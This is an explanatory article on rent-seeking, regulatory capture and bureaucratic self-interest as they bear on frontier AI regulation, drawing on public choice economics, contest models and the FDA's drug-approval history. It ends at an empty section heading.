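# Rent-seeking and regulator self-interest in AI governance: how agencies and incumbent firms shape the rules

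## What rent-seeking and regulatory capture mean

Rent-seeking is trying to gain income through government action without producing anything of value, for instance by lobbying for a tariff, a subsidy or a rule that hampers competitors. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry's influence on policymakers leads to policy that goes against the public interest. Scholars developed both ideas in the second half of the twentieth century. The idea of rent-seeking came from the study of tariffs, monopolies and import licences, and the idea of capture came largely from the record of American regulation in industries such as railways and trucking. People now use both ideas in arguments about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the firms that build them.

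### Rent and rent-seeking

Economic rent is income above the amount needed to keep a worker, a resource or a firm in its present use. In Econlib's encyclopedia entry on rent seeking, David Henderson explains that if his job pays $150,000 and he would stay in it for anything over $130,000, then $20,000 of his pay is rent. A company in a protected market likewise earns rent when it can charge more than it needs to stay in business.

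There is nothing wrong with wanting such income. An employee who asks for a raise wants rent, and the employer is free to refuse. A company that brings out a better product also hopes to earn more than it could elsewhere. *Rent Seeking*, a chapter in the *Encyclopedia of Law and Economics*, reserves "profit seeking" for this market version, which creates new wealth, and "rent seeking" for the political version, which uses up resources to transfer existing wealth.

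Suppose a steel firm spends $1 million on lobbying and advertising for limits on imported steel, and wins. The higher price of steel transfers money from buyers to the firm. The $1 million is a loss to society because it bought the time of lobbyists and copywriters who could have made something useful. The economist Gordon Tullock drew attention to this loss in 1967, and Anne Krueger named the practice rent-seeking in 1974, in a study of poor countries with heavily regulated economies. She estimated that regulation in India in 1964 created rents worth 7.3 percent of national income, and that import licences alone created rents of about 15 percent of Turkey's gross national product in 1968. Those figures measure the rents people could win. Krueger did not estimate how much they spent pursuing them, and Tullock later concluded, tentatively, that such spending in democracies is not very large.

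### Public choice and the view it challenged

Public choice is the study of politics on the assumption that voters, officials and firms pursue their own interests. James Buchanan, one of its founders, called it "politics without romance". He was contrasting it with the older public-interest view, in which officials are benevolent servants who carry out the will of the people, and governments regulate industries because the public needs protection.

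Economists who study public choice accept that people care about their families, friends and communities, William Shughart explains in Econlib's entry on the subject. They assume only that self-interest is people's chief motive and that entering politics does not change their motives. Their incentives do change. Someone who buys a house receives the whole benefit of the choice and bears the whole cost. When local taxes pay for a flood barrier, owners on the floodplain gain most and will vote for it. Owners on high ground, for whom the barrier is worth less than it costs them, have to pay too if they lose the vote, even though nobody has acted corruptly. Shughart concludes that electing better people will not, by itself, lead to much better government, and that reformers should look to the rules under which people act.

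In 1971, the economist George Stigler applied this way of thinking to regulation and argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. But public choice analysis starts by assuming that people act in their own interest, and that assumption cannot establish what happened at any particular agency. An official who wants a promotion, for example, may find that doing the job well is the surest way to get one.

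### The two parts of capture

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms. It lists 15 such mechanisms, from ordinary lobbying to steering academic research.

Without the condition about the outcome, every meeting between a company and a ministry would count as capture. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable, since companies can give regulators technical knowledge and information about their systems that the regulators would otherwise lack. A firm that successfully lobbies for a rule that benefits the public has influenced policy without capturing it.

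Without the condition about influence, every bad rule would count as capture. Legislators and agencies make mistakes, and a badly designed rule can enrich an industry that never asked for it. Even a careful finding that a regulation's costs exceed its benefits casts doubt only on the policy's wisdom and does not by itself establish capture, as a ProMarket article points out.

The public interest is the harder of the two conditions to pin down, and it is especially contested for AI. Wei and colleagues' 17 expert interviews produced 14 different goals for AI regulation. If the largest developers lobbied for a law requiring government permission to release a frontier model, people could disagree about whether the law served the public. Someone who expects such models to put biological weapons within reach of amateurs may think it does, while someone who considers that danger remote will see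 a law that shuts out small competitors for no good reason. The two may agree on every fact about who lobbied whom. They disagree about capture because they disagree about how dangerous AI is, which records of lobbying meetings cannot settle.

### Strict rules, weak rules and self-serving agencies

According to Wei and colleagues, most commentators on AI governance use "regulatory capture" only to mean entry-protecting capture, in which incumbents support stringent requirements, such as licensing, to block newcomers. Incumbents are the firms already established in the market when a rule is made. They bear the cost of the rule too, but still benefit because it hurts their rivals more.

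In weakening capture, by contrast, an industry uses its influence to obtain lax rules, lax enforcement or no rules at all. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call this "corrosive" capture and observe that much if not most of the discussion of capture in recent decades has been about it. In one of their examples, two US federal banking regulators, the Office of Thrift Supervision and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not apply to the institutions they supervised. Carpenter and Moss present such cases as plausible but unproved capture. They also suggest that firms might find it easier to organise a campaign for weaker rules than one for entry barriers, because lower costs could benefit business generally, whereas an entry barrier helps some firms and hurts others.

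Regulator self-interest can lead an agency to fail the public even without industry influence. The agency may seek a larger budget or a wider remit for its own sake, or delay decisions because officials fear blame for a mistake more than blame for waiting. Public choice theory covers this behavior, but it is not capture because no company caused it. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) makes a public choice case against technology-specific legislation. It discusses capture by large technology companies under a separate heading from selective enforcement and "principal-agent problems", which arise when people hired to act for others pursue their own aims.

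The distinction matters because these failures need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse. Repeal may be the right remedy for a rule whose main effect is to keep competitors out. But if an industry has weakened a rule that the public needs, repeal would give the industry the rest of what it wanted, and Carpenter and Moss suggest that wholesale replacement may be better. Limits on lobbying would do little to restrain an agency that is expanding for its own reasons. A single bill can also suffer from more than one failure. For example, a large developer might welcome a licence requirement that small firms cannot meet and also press for safety tests that its own models will easily pass.

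Capture also varies in severity. Suppose a safety rule would bring the public net benefits of $100 million a year without industry influence, but lobbying reduces them to $60 million. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture because the public is still better off than with no rule. If lobbying pushed the net benefits below zero, the capture would be strong, and the public would be better off if the rule were repealed or replaced. "Weak" refers to the amount of damage, so a very strict rule can be weakly captured. So can a rule that officials wrote entirely to please an industry, as long as the public still gains on balance. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is fairly common. If they are right, evidence of capture is more often a reason to repair a rule than to abolish it.

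### What it takes to prove capture

Accusations of capture are cheap, and Carpenter and Moss think that scholars as well as journalists have made them too freely. They ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

- what the public interest required, in terms definite enough that a critic could show the account to be wrong;
- that policy shifted away from the public interest and towards the interest of the industry;
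- that the industry acted deliberately to bring this about, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Most claims of regulatory capture lack good evidence of the industry's action and intent. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi examined a federal limit on cotton dust in workplaces. He noted that large firms stopped pressing for changes once they had paid to comply, and he presumed that the cost of compliance now kept newcomers out. This identified a motive and a benefit, but did not show that the firms did anything to keep the rule. Carpenter and Moss reply that the firms' silence has other possible explanations, including inertia, public support for the rule, and the many points in American lawmaking at which a change can stall.

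In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, which had created the first national regulator of railways. He wrote that the commission would grow more inclined with age to take the railways' view. The letter shows that one interested observer expected capture, but it does not record what the commission did. Scholars and politicians have nonetheless quoted it ever since as proof of early capture.

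The insistence on action is justified because every regulation moves money from some people to others, so a researcher who looks for winners will almost certainly find them, as the economist Roger Noll warned. Stigler's advice to deduce a law's true purpose from its effects therefore risks mistaking anyone who gains from the law for its intended beneficiary. Several generations of statistical researchers have found that agency decisions correlate with industry's wishes, but Carpenter notes in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013) that few have ruled out the possibility that public and industry interests coincided.

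This test is hard to meet. Companies seldom write down a plan to harm the public, and some officials absorb an industry's outlook so gradually that neither side could say when it happened. Carpenter and Moss concede that their test may miss real cases, but they accept this because they think false accusations are currently far more common. Even their best American example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into the airline business, does not quite pass. Critics argued all three points, but proof that the airlines' own actions caused the policy "remains elusive". The test therefore works better as a checklist than as a way to sort agencies into captured and clean. Showing that a rule favours incumbents, and that they lobbied for it, is useful even if the harm to the public remains in dispute.

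Accusations of capture can also be self-serving. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, used data on 41 regulations and guidance documents from the Food and Drug Administration, the US medicines regulator, to argue that organisations are more likely to call rule-making captured when they fail to get their way. Wei and colleagues have similar doubts about the AI debate, where some of the loudest complaints of capture have come from companies whose interests they appear to serve.

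### The kinds of rule proposed for frontier AI

How vulnerable a rule is to these failures depends partly on what it requires developers to do. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines four main American proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. The other two options usually discussed are pre-release testing and liability.

- **Disclosure:** developers must publish certain information about their practices, their models or the models' outputs.
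- **Registration:** developers must file information about a model with the government, generally before they may operate it.
- **Licensing:** nobody may train or release a model of the relevant kind without official permission, which normally follows a substantial review.
- **Auditing:** an independent examiner checks a model or a company against stated requirements.
- **Pre-release testing:** the developer, an outside specialist or a government body tests a model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it.
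- **Liability:** courts can order the developer of a model, or the business that puts it to use, to pay for harm it causes.

Many proposals exempt developers below a threshold of computation, revenue or capability. Liability can work without a new agency or statute, which is why Dickinson prefers it. The general law of negligence and fraud already covers AI companies.

The labels "disclosure", "registration" and "licensing" don't reliably show how a rule works. Guha and colleagues point out that a disclosure duty with extraordinary compliance costs can limit who is able to develop AI, much as a licence does. Licensing proposals usually include registration and testing. Pesticide "registration" in the United States is effectively a licence, because the Environmental Protection Agency weighs the costs and benefits of a product's use before deciding whether to approve it.

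## How a rule becomes a prize that firms compete for

A permit that few companies can get is valuable, so companies will spend money to get one. Economists have tried to work out how much companies will spend, which of them will succeed, and how fully politicians will meet their demands. The simplest models predict far more spending than researchers have found in American politics.

### The cost of winning a privilege

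In the 1950s, economists measured the harm from a monopoly by the sales it prevented. When a monopolist raises its price, some customers go without the product even though they would have paid more than it cost to make. Other customers pay the higher price, but economists treated their extra payment as a transfer to the monopolist, not a loss to society. Arnold Harberger used this approach to estimate that monopoly cost the United States 0.07 percent of national output in 1929, and most estimates for tariffs were also well below one percent. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, recalls that economists had long denounced monopoly and found these figures almost impossibly small.

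The economist Harvey Leibenstein suggested that protected firms grow lax and let their costs rise. Tullock doubted that owners would give up profits so easily, and suspected that they had already spent much of the money on getting protection. If a firm could earn $100 by driving out its competitors at a cost of $99, it would go ahead, and its accounts would show a profit of only $1. An economist reading those accounts would conclude that the monopoly did little harm, although the firm had used up $99 worth of resources to create it.

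Tullock compared this to theft. The money a burglar takes is a transfer, but the burglar's time and the householder's locks are real costs. In the same way, the cost of a tariff includes both the industry's campaign for it and any campaign by consumers to stop it. Tullock had trouble publishing the argument, and George Stigler rejected it for the *Journal of Political Economy*, saying the ideas were already well known.

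Krueger's *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* describes how people compete for import licences. Where officials give out licences in proportion to factory capacity, firms build capacity they don't need. Where officials divide licences among all applicants, too many small importers enter the business. Where officials decide case by case, firms send people to the capital, pay bribes, or hire officials' relatives and retired officials. Krueger pointed out that bribes are more than transfers, because people also compete for the jobs that attract them, for example by spending years getting the right qualifications.

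In her model, farmers leave the land to seek import licences until the average income of importers and licence-seekers falls to the farm wage. At that point, the wages that unsuccessful licence-seekers could have earned on farms add up to the total value of the rents. She therefore thought the value of the rents could be used to estimate the waste, provided that people compete for them.

Krueger's figure for India, 7.3 percent of national income, was rough. About 70 percent of it came from import licences. A government committee had valued these at one to five times their face value, and Krueger cautiously assumed three-quarters of the value of imports. For Turkey she had prices for a sample covering about a tenth of imports. She allowed wholesalers a 50 percent markup on the cost of landing the goods and attributed the rest of the wholesale price to the licence. Mohammad and Whalley (1984),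 in *Rent Seeking in India*, later included controls on capital, goods and labour markets and arrived at 30 to 45 percent of India's national output. Their estimate depends on the assumption, which Krueger also made, that the waste equals the value of the rents.

### How much would three firms spend?

In 1980 Tullock published a model that lets us check the assumption. It works like a lottery in which firms buy tickets, so each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the firms' total spending. Suppose three AI developers each want the government to adopt their own safety test as the official one, which would be worth $900 million to the winner.

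Let R be the value of the prize, x a firm's own spending and S the combined spending of its rivals. The firm's expected gain is:

R × x/(x + S) − x

The firm should keep spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when R × S/(x + S)² = 1. If there are n identical firms, they all spend the same amount, so S = (n − 1)x. Solving for x gives:

- spending by each firm: (n − 1)R/n²
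- spending by all firms together: (n − 1)R/n

The three developers therefore spend $200 million each, or $600 million in all. Each has a one-in-three chance of winning $900 million, so its expected gain after costs is $100 million. If one developer raised its spending to $250 million while the others stayed at $200 million, it would have a 38 percent chance of winning, but its expected gain would fall to about $96 million. All three would do better if they could agree to spend nothing and draw lots, since each would then expect to gain $300 million.

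| Number of firms | Each spends | All spend | Share of the $900 million prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $225 million | $450 million | 50% |
| 3 | $200 million | $600 million | 67% |
| 10 | $81 million | $810 million | 90% |

With more firms, each spends less, but the total approaches the full value of the prize. In this model, the rent is therefore a reasonable estimate of waste when many firms compete, but too high an estimate when only a few do.

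The results also depend on how strongly money affects the decision. If a firm's influence grows only with the square root of its spending, the three developers spend $300 million in total instead of $600 million. At the other extreme, the biggest spender always wins and the losers get nothing back. In that case, firms on average spend the entire value of the prize (Hillman and Ursprung 2016, *Where are the Rent Seekers?*).

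Spending also depends on how much each firm values winning. Suppose that only two firms compete, and that winning is worth $900 million to an incumbent but $300 million to a newcomer. Formulas in *The theory of contests*, a 2007 survey by Corchón, imply that the incumbent spends about $169 million, the newcomer spends about $56 million, and the incumbent wins three times out of four. Their combined spending is half of what it would be if winning were worth $900 million to both, so low lobbying spending may indicate a one-sided contest rather than a small prize.

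Tullock's model also assumes a single decision, whereas a bill may have to pass a committee and two chambers before an agency writes the detailed rules. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that in contests with several rounds, expected spending stays below the value of the prize, although the upper limit on that spending approaches the prize's value as the minimum number of rounds needed to win increases. Finally, Tullock's model counts all spending as waste, even when lobbying gives officials information they need.

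### Why a few firms organise better than millions of customers

Many rules benefit every firm in an industry, including those that didn't lobby for them, so each firm would prefer the others to pay for the lobbying. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a small group with a lot at stake can often overcome this problem, while a large group whose members each have little at stake usually can't.

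Suppose a licensing rule would bring three companies $300 million each and cost 100 million customers $10 each. The customers would lose $1 billion, more than the $900 million the companies would gain. Suppose also that either side could shift the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points with a $20 million campaign. That shift is worth $30 million to each company, so any one of them would pay for the campaign even if the other two gave nothing.

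The customers' campaign would be worth $100 million to them as a group, five times its cost, but only $1 to each of them. A customer who gave that dollar would pay for one twenty-millionth of the campaign and make no noticeable difference, so it makes sense for every customer to leave the funding to the others. For most people, even reading about the rule would take more than $10 worth of time. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese points out that voters who do not follow an issue cannot punish politicians for acting against them. Dickinson applies Olson's argument to technology law and expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to restrain them.

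An industry of thirty firms with $30 million each at stake would find it harder to organise. The same campaign would be worth $3 million to each firm, so none would pay for it alone. They would need a trade association that could get its members to contribute.

Later work suggests that the number of members matters less than Olson thought. Corchón reports that the larger group spends more in total if everyone on both sides cares equally about winning and each person finds every additional contribution harder to make than the last. Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray showed in 2001 that a smaller group can spend more when the winners must divide the prize, because each member's share is larger. In the licensing example, the companies' advantage comes mainly from having $300 million at stake instead of $10.

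### Stigler's market for regulation

Stigler once believed that regulation had little effect. According to the University of Chicago's business school, he reached that view after studying electricity prices with Claire Friedland in the early 1960s, and gradually abandoned it as evidence accumulated. *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) treated regulation as a good that industries demand and politicians supply in return for votes and money. Stigler argued that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit, but he allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey.

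An industry may want four things from the state: cash, control over the entry of new firms, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. Stigler thought that most industries preferred control over entry to cash, and used oil as an example. Import quotas cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, and he reckoned that the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive. But a cash subsidy would have attracted new refineries, and the existing refiners would have had to share it with them. By the same reasoning, an established AI developer might value a grant open to everyone less than a licensing law that newcomers could not satisfy.

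Stigler's main evidence came from trucking. Trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways, and by the early 1930s every state limited truck sizes and weights. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, and therefore did not compete with trains, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more.

Stigler then compared truck weight limits across the states. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks, where longer railway journeys made trucks less of a threat to the railways, and where more of the highways had good surfaces. All three relationships were statistically significant. The first two fit his theory well, but the third would also be expected if officials wanted to protect weak roads from damage. The limits also hurt the trucking industry, which they regulated. The evidence therefore shows organised groups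 influencing a rule, and in particular railways holding back a competitor, but it does not show truckers acquiring their own regulation.

Federal licensing of trucking firms is a better example. The number of licensed carriers fell for years, even though the freight they hauled grew immensely and more than 5,000 applications for new certificates arrived each year. Stigler added that trucking had no economies of scale that could justify keeping newcomers out.

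He also looked at when each state began to license occupations such as barbers, dentists and pharmacists. He expected licensing to come earlier where an occupation made up more of the workforce and more of its members lived in large cities, which would make it easier for them to organise. The statistically significant results all matched this expectation, but more than half of his results were not significant. ProMarket calls the analysis crude and notes that Stigler himself described it as illustrative. Two case studies could not establish a general rule about regulation.

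### Why politicians give industry only part of what it wants

Stigler recognised that an industry rarely gets everything that would maximise its profits. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of the oil they used, but the largest only 3.8 percent, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Regulatory procedures also cause expensive delays, and outsiders get a say, as when towns resist the closure of an unprofitable railway line.

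Sam Peltzman, a colleague of Stigler's at Chicago, turned such limits into a general theory in 1976. In his model, a politician needs support from both producers and consumers, and loses some of one group's support by pleasing the other. Consider a product that costs $20 to make and sells 100 − P units at a price of P dollars. The industry earns its maximum profit of $1,600 at a price of $60. Cutting the price to $55 would reduce that profit by only $25 but leave customers $212.50 better off. A politician who wants to stay in office will therefore keep the price below the industry's ideal. Similarly, a small increase above the competitive price may win the industry's support without angering many customers, so Peltzman expected regulated prices to settle between the competitive price and the industry's ideal.

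Peltzman concluded that regulation has the most to offer producers in industries close to perfect competition, and consumers in industries close to monopoly. His theory is more realistic than Stigler's, but it is harder to test because it is consistent with rules that help consumers as well as rules that help firms.

Looking back, Peltzman thought that capture explained trucking regulation and occupational licensing but could not easily explain the environmental and other "social" regulation that was spreading when Stigler wrote. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) suggests that capture may be more likely over time when a government sets prices and decides who may enter a market than when it regulates health, safety or the environment. Rules for frontier AI could fit both categories, because their stated purpose is usually safety but a licensing law would also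 control entry. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepts that powerful private interests distort regulation, but argues that this does not always make regulation worse than the problem it addresses.

### Why there is so little money in politics

In 1972 Tullock pointed out that American campaign spending was only about $200 million, although the decisions at stake were worth hundreds of billions. This is a puzzle because we would expect companies to spend billions to influence decisions worth that much. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002), in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, found that the puzzle remained three decades later.

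| Industry | Campaign contributions in 2000 | Government money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | $13.2 million | $134 billion in contracts, 2000 |
| Oil and gas | $33.6 million | $1.7 billion in energy subsidies, 1999 |
| Crops | $3.3 million | $22.1 billion in loans and price supports, 2000 |
| Dairy | $1.3 million | almost $1 billion in price supports under a 2002 law |

These comparisons exaggerate the gap, because most of the money in a defence contract pays for making weapons and is not rent. But even if only one percent of the contracts' value was rent, that would be about a hundred times what the industry gave. Sugar producers gave $192,000 in 1985 and kept a programme worth more than $5 billion to them over five years. If returns like that were generally available, most large companies would donate as much as they could. But 40 percent of the 500 largest American companies had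 no political action committee, the type of fund that firms and other groups use to give to federal candidates. Only 4 percent of these committees' contributions to congressional candidates were at or near the legal limit.

Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that most donations are a form of political participation, not an investment. Individuals gave almost $2.4 billion of the roughly $3 billion that candidates and parties raised for the 2000 elections, with an average donation of about $115 per person. Only about one in four earlier studies supported the idea that contributions buy legislators' votes. When Ansolabehere and colleagues accounted for lasting differences between legislators and between their constituencies, the relationship between money and votes largely disappeared.

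This is good evidence against the idea that companies routinely buy votes with donations. It is weaker evidence about influence in general, because companies can also hire lobbyists and lawyers, fund research or offer jobs to former officials. Much of the waste Krueger described was in unneeded factories and undersized importing firms, which would not appear in any record of political spending.

Companies may also spend little because each hopes that others in its industry will pay. Tullock thought this was part of the answer, and Hillman and Ursprung show how large the effect could be. Suppose three companies would each gain $300 million from a rule, and each of their rivals would lose $300 million. Each company considers only its own stake when deciding how much to spend. In their model, the two sides together spend $150 million, whereas three firms competing for a $900 million prize that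 only one of them can win would spend $600 million in total.

Gary Becker, another Chicago economist, was more optimistic. He expected only the less wasteful policies to survive, because the victims of a wasteful policy lose more than its beneficiaries gain and so have more reason to fight it. Toke Aidt replied in 2003 that this works only if all the affected groups are organised. The customers in the licensing example would lose more than the companies would gain, but they still have no reason to contribute.

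Tullock's favourite explanation was that voters punish politicians for open favours, so politicians have to disguise them. A city government that wants to reward its bus drivers might run nearly empty buses instead of raising their pay. The drivers get only part of the money, and the rest is spent on running the buses. Because the drivers' gain is smaller, people spend less competing for it, but the public pays more than it would for an open gift worth the same to the drivers. If Tullock is right, an industry that spends little on politics may still obtain rules that cost everyone else a lot.

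## How regulators' own interests shape what they do

Economists first assumed that officials want larger budgets. Later research suggests that many care more about doing interesting work and avoiding mistakes that the public will notice.

### An agency that wants the largest possible budget

William Niskanen, an economist who had worked at the US Department of Defense, proposed the budget theory in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968) and developed it in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He assumed that agency heads try to get the largest budget they can. He argued that an official's salary, power and public reputation tend to rise with the agency's budget, and that even an official who mainly wants to do good can do more of it with more money.

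Suppose a legislature pays an agency to inspect laboratories. Each batch of inspections costs $6 million, and each additional batch is worth less than the one before. If Q is the number of batches, the marginal value of inspection is 10 − Q, in millions of dollars per batch. The best output is the one at which marginal value equals marginal cost:

10 − Q = 6, so Q = 4

The total value of the inspections is 10Q − Q²/2. Four batches are therefore worth $32 million and cost $24 million, which leaves a surplus of $8 million. But an agency that wants the largest budget will keep expanding until the total value only just covers the total cost:

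10Q − Q²/2 = 6Q, so Q = 8

| Supplier | Batches | Total value | Total cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private monopoly | 2 | $18 million | $12 million | $6 million |
| Best output | 4 | $32 million | $24 million | $8 million |
| Budget-maximising agency | 8 | $48 million | $48 million | none |

The agency's last four batches of inspections cost $24 million but are worth only $16 million, and this $8 million loss cancels out the gain from the first four. The agency carries out too many inspections, but it does each one as cheaply as possible, so an auditor would find no waste. A private monopolist would carry out too few inspections but would still preserve three-quarters of the possible surplus.

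The legislature accepts this bad deal because the agency makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a whole programme for a whole budget, an insight Niskanen credited to Gordon Tullock. The agency is also the only supplier, and knows much more than the legislature about what inspections cost. If the cost fell to $3 million a batch, the agency would carry out ten batches, the point at which further inspections have no value. The legislature would be willing to pay $50 million for work that cost $30 million. Niskanen called such a difference "fat", and noted that the agency would have no reason to reveal it.

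The theory is a better fit for agencies that provide services than for agencies that regulate companies, because companies pay most of the cost of complying with rules. A regulator that doubles the number of tests a company must run may need hardly any more staff. A regulator with a small budget can therefore impose far too much regulation.

Niskanen revised part of his theory in 1975. In *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013), his former student David Weimer recalls that Niskanen was troubled that agencies in the usual version of the model produced too much but wasted nothing. In the revised version, officials want income and perks, and care about the gap between their budget and the lowest cost of doing the work. Civil service rules prevent them from taking some of that gap as profit, as a private manager can, so they take it in other forms, such as an easier job with less pressure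 to keep everyone busy.

Legislatures can also bargain. If the legislature in the example learned that a batch cost $6 million, it could order four and refuse to pay for more. Miller and Moe showed in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (1983) that budget-maximising officials do not necessarily produce too much when the legislature can bargain.

The early evidence did not favour Niskanen either. His model implies that agencies respond strongly to costs. In the example, a 10 percent fall in the cost of a batch would lead the agency to produce 15 percent more. McGuire (1981), in *Budget Maximizing Governmental Agencies*, found that existing research on government services did not support predictions of this kind. Weimer calls the later record mixed. The theory is hard to test without also making assumptions about how closely the legislature watches the agency.

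### What officials want besides money

If officials want their agencies to grow so that they can earn more, people in growing agencies should have higher salaries. Johnson and Libecap (1989), in *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat*, found no significant relationship between agency growth and salary in a random sample of US federal office workers. Civil service rules largely insulated their pay from both increases and cuts in their agency's budget.

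Surveys also suggest that many officials do not want more spending. In 1996 and 1997, the political scientist Julie Dolan asked senior US civil servants and members of the public about 15 government programmes. Government Executive (2002) reported that the officials were keener than the public to raise spending on only two, the environment and foreign aid. About 47 percent of the public wanted to spend more on Social Security, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the officials. Officials at the health department wanted less spending than the public did on health care and AIDS research, which their own department handled. Dolan acknowledged that officials may have known more about how much the government was already spending.

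Arapis and Bowling (2020), in *From Maximizing to Minimizing*, analysed eight surveys of American state agency heads, conducted between 1974 and 2008, with about 9,500 responses in all. A notable number wanted neither their agency's budget nor the state's to grow. The surveys are good evidence that not all officials want larger budgets, but weaker evidence about what officials do, because an agency head who privately wants no increase may still ask for one.

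The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy offered a different account of officials' self-interest in 1991. A larger budget benefits everyone in an agency, but senior officials do most of the work of winning it. He argued that they would gain more from changing what their own jobs involve. Dunleavy expected them to seek policy work in small, prestigious offices close to ministers, and to hand routine administration to others. This theory of "bureau-shaping" could explain why senior officials sometimes accept budget cuts that Niskanen would have expected them to fight.

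From 1988, the British government moved much of its administrative work into separate "Next Steps" agencies, apparently as Dunleavy's theory would predict. For *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000) interviewed 77 serving and retired senior civil servants from four departments. They concluded that politicians had played the main part in creating the agencies. Some officials enjoyed management, and senior officials did more of it after the reform. The interviewees may have misremembered their motives or made them sound better than they were, but they were the people Dunleavy expected to have reshaped their departments.

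In 1991 Niskanen accepted that some officials are "zealots" for their agency's work, and said that in government he had been a zealot for efficiency. Officials who are zealots for their agency's work might expand the agency out of conviction, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether they were serving the public, the agency or both.

### Why delay can be safer than approval

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter thinks that regulators care above all about their reputations. His main example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *Reputation and Power* (2010), he argues that a reputation for competence and vigilance gave the agency its power over a rich drug industry but also limited what it could do. He told the Harvard Gazette in *Prying the lid off the FDA* (2002) that the agency is slow because "it doesn't want to make visible mistakes".

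A regulator can make a mistake by approving a harmful product or by delaying a useful one. When it approves a harmful drug, doctors can often identify the victims, and journalists can find out who signed the approval. When it delays a useful drug, some patients die who would have lived, but their death certificates name the disease, and their families may never learn that a treatment existed.

Suppose a new drug has a 90 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives a year and a 10 percent chance of killing 2,000 people before doctors discover the danger. Another year of tests would settle the question. On average, waiting would lead to 900 deaths and prevent 200, so the public would be better off with immediate approval. But suppose people blame the regulator for every death from an approved drug and for only one in ten deaths from delay. The regulator then expects blame for 200 deaths if it approves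 the drug now and 90 if it waits, so it waits.

An official could make this choice in good faith. Someone who reads reports of drug injuries every day, and never meets the patients waiting for new drugs, could come to believe that caution does little harm.

Delay attracts attention when the people it harms are organised. Carpenter found that the FDA approved arthritis drugs faster than asthma drugs, although asthma caused more deaths and hospital stays. He attributed this to the greater political influence of arthritis patients, who tended to be older and richer. But he also found that the FDA approved drugs faster for diseases that kept people in hospital longer, and he rejected the claim that it favoured drugs with the largest markets. An agency protecting its reputation may therefore serve the public well, at least when the public can see what it is doing.

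*Arbiter of science* (2012) examined 839 drug applications that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2004, and found that firms with higher scientific standing got faster approvals. Their advantage grew after a major drug withdrawal. The withdrawal may have frightened officials into relying more on well-known firms, although those firms may also have submitted better applications.

### What happened with medicines

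In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly asked for more evidence of its safety. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia realised that the drug was causing severe birth defects. Thousands of children were born with damaged limbs, very few of them American. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal, and in 1962 Congress passed a stricter drug law.

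Until 1962, companies had to show that a drug was safe, and could start selling it if the FDA did not object in time. A law passed that year also required proof that the drug worked, and made companies wait for the agency's approval. Peltzman published the best-known study of the law's effects in 1973. Companies had introduced about 42 new drugs a year between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between sales and new drugs to estimate how many drugs companies would have introduced without the law, and concluded that the law explained the whole decline.

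He then looked for benefits. If the law had removed many useless drugs, doctors should have been less likely to abandon new drugs after trying them. He found little sign of this and estimated that the law harmed patients about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their medicines.

Both halves of this conclusion are open to dispute. In a 1978 study, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States between the early and late 1960s, but also fell about threefold in Britain. Roughly half of the rise in the cost of discovering an American drug may therefore have had nothing to do with the 1962 law. As for the benefits, the FDA later reviewed the effectiveness of drugs it had approved before 1962. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, far more than Peltzman's results would suggest.

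Other researchers looked for drugs that reached Americans late. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared nine fields of medicine in 1973 and found nearly four times as many new drugs available only in Britain as only in the United States, a gap he called the "drug lag". One of the British drugs was practolol, a beta blocker that he thought could save 10,000 American lives a year. British doctors then discovered that it could seriously damage patients' eyes, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Large trials later showed that other beta blockers saved the lives of people who had suffered heart attacks. The United States was therefore right to be cautious about practolol, but many people probably died because it was slow to use beta blockers as a class.

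Regulators' wish to avoid blame could explain much of this caution. Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, said in 1974 that he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings criticising its approvals were too numerous to count.

### What deadlines and fees changed

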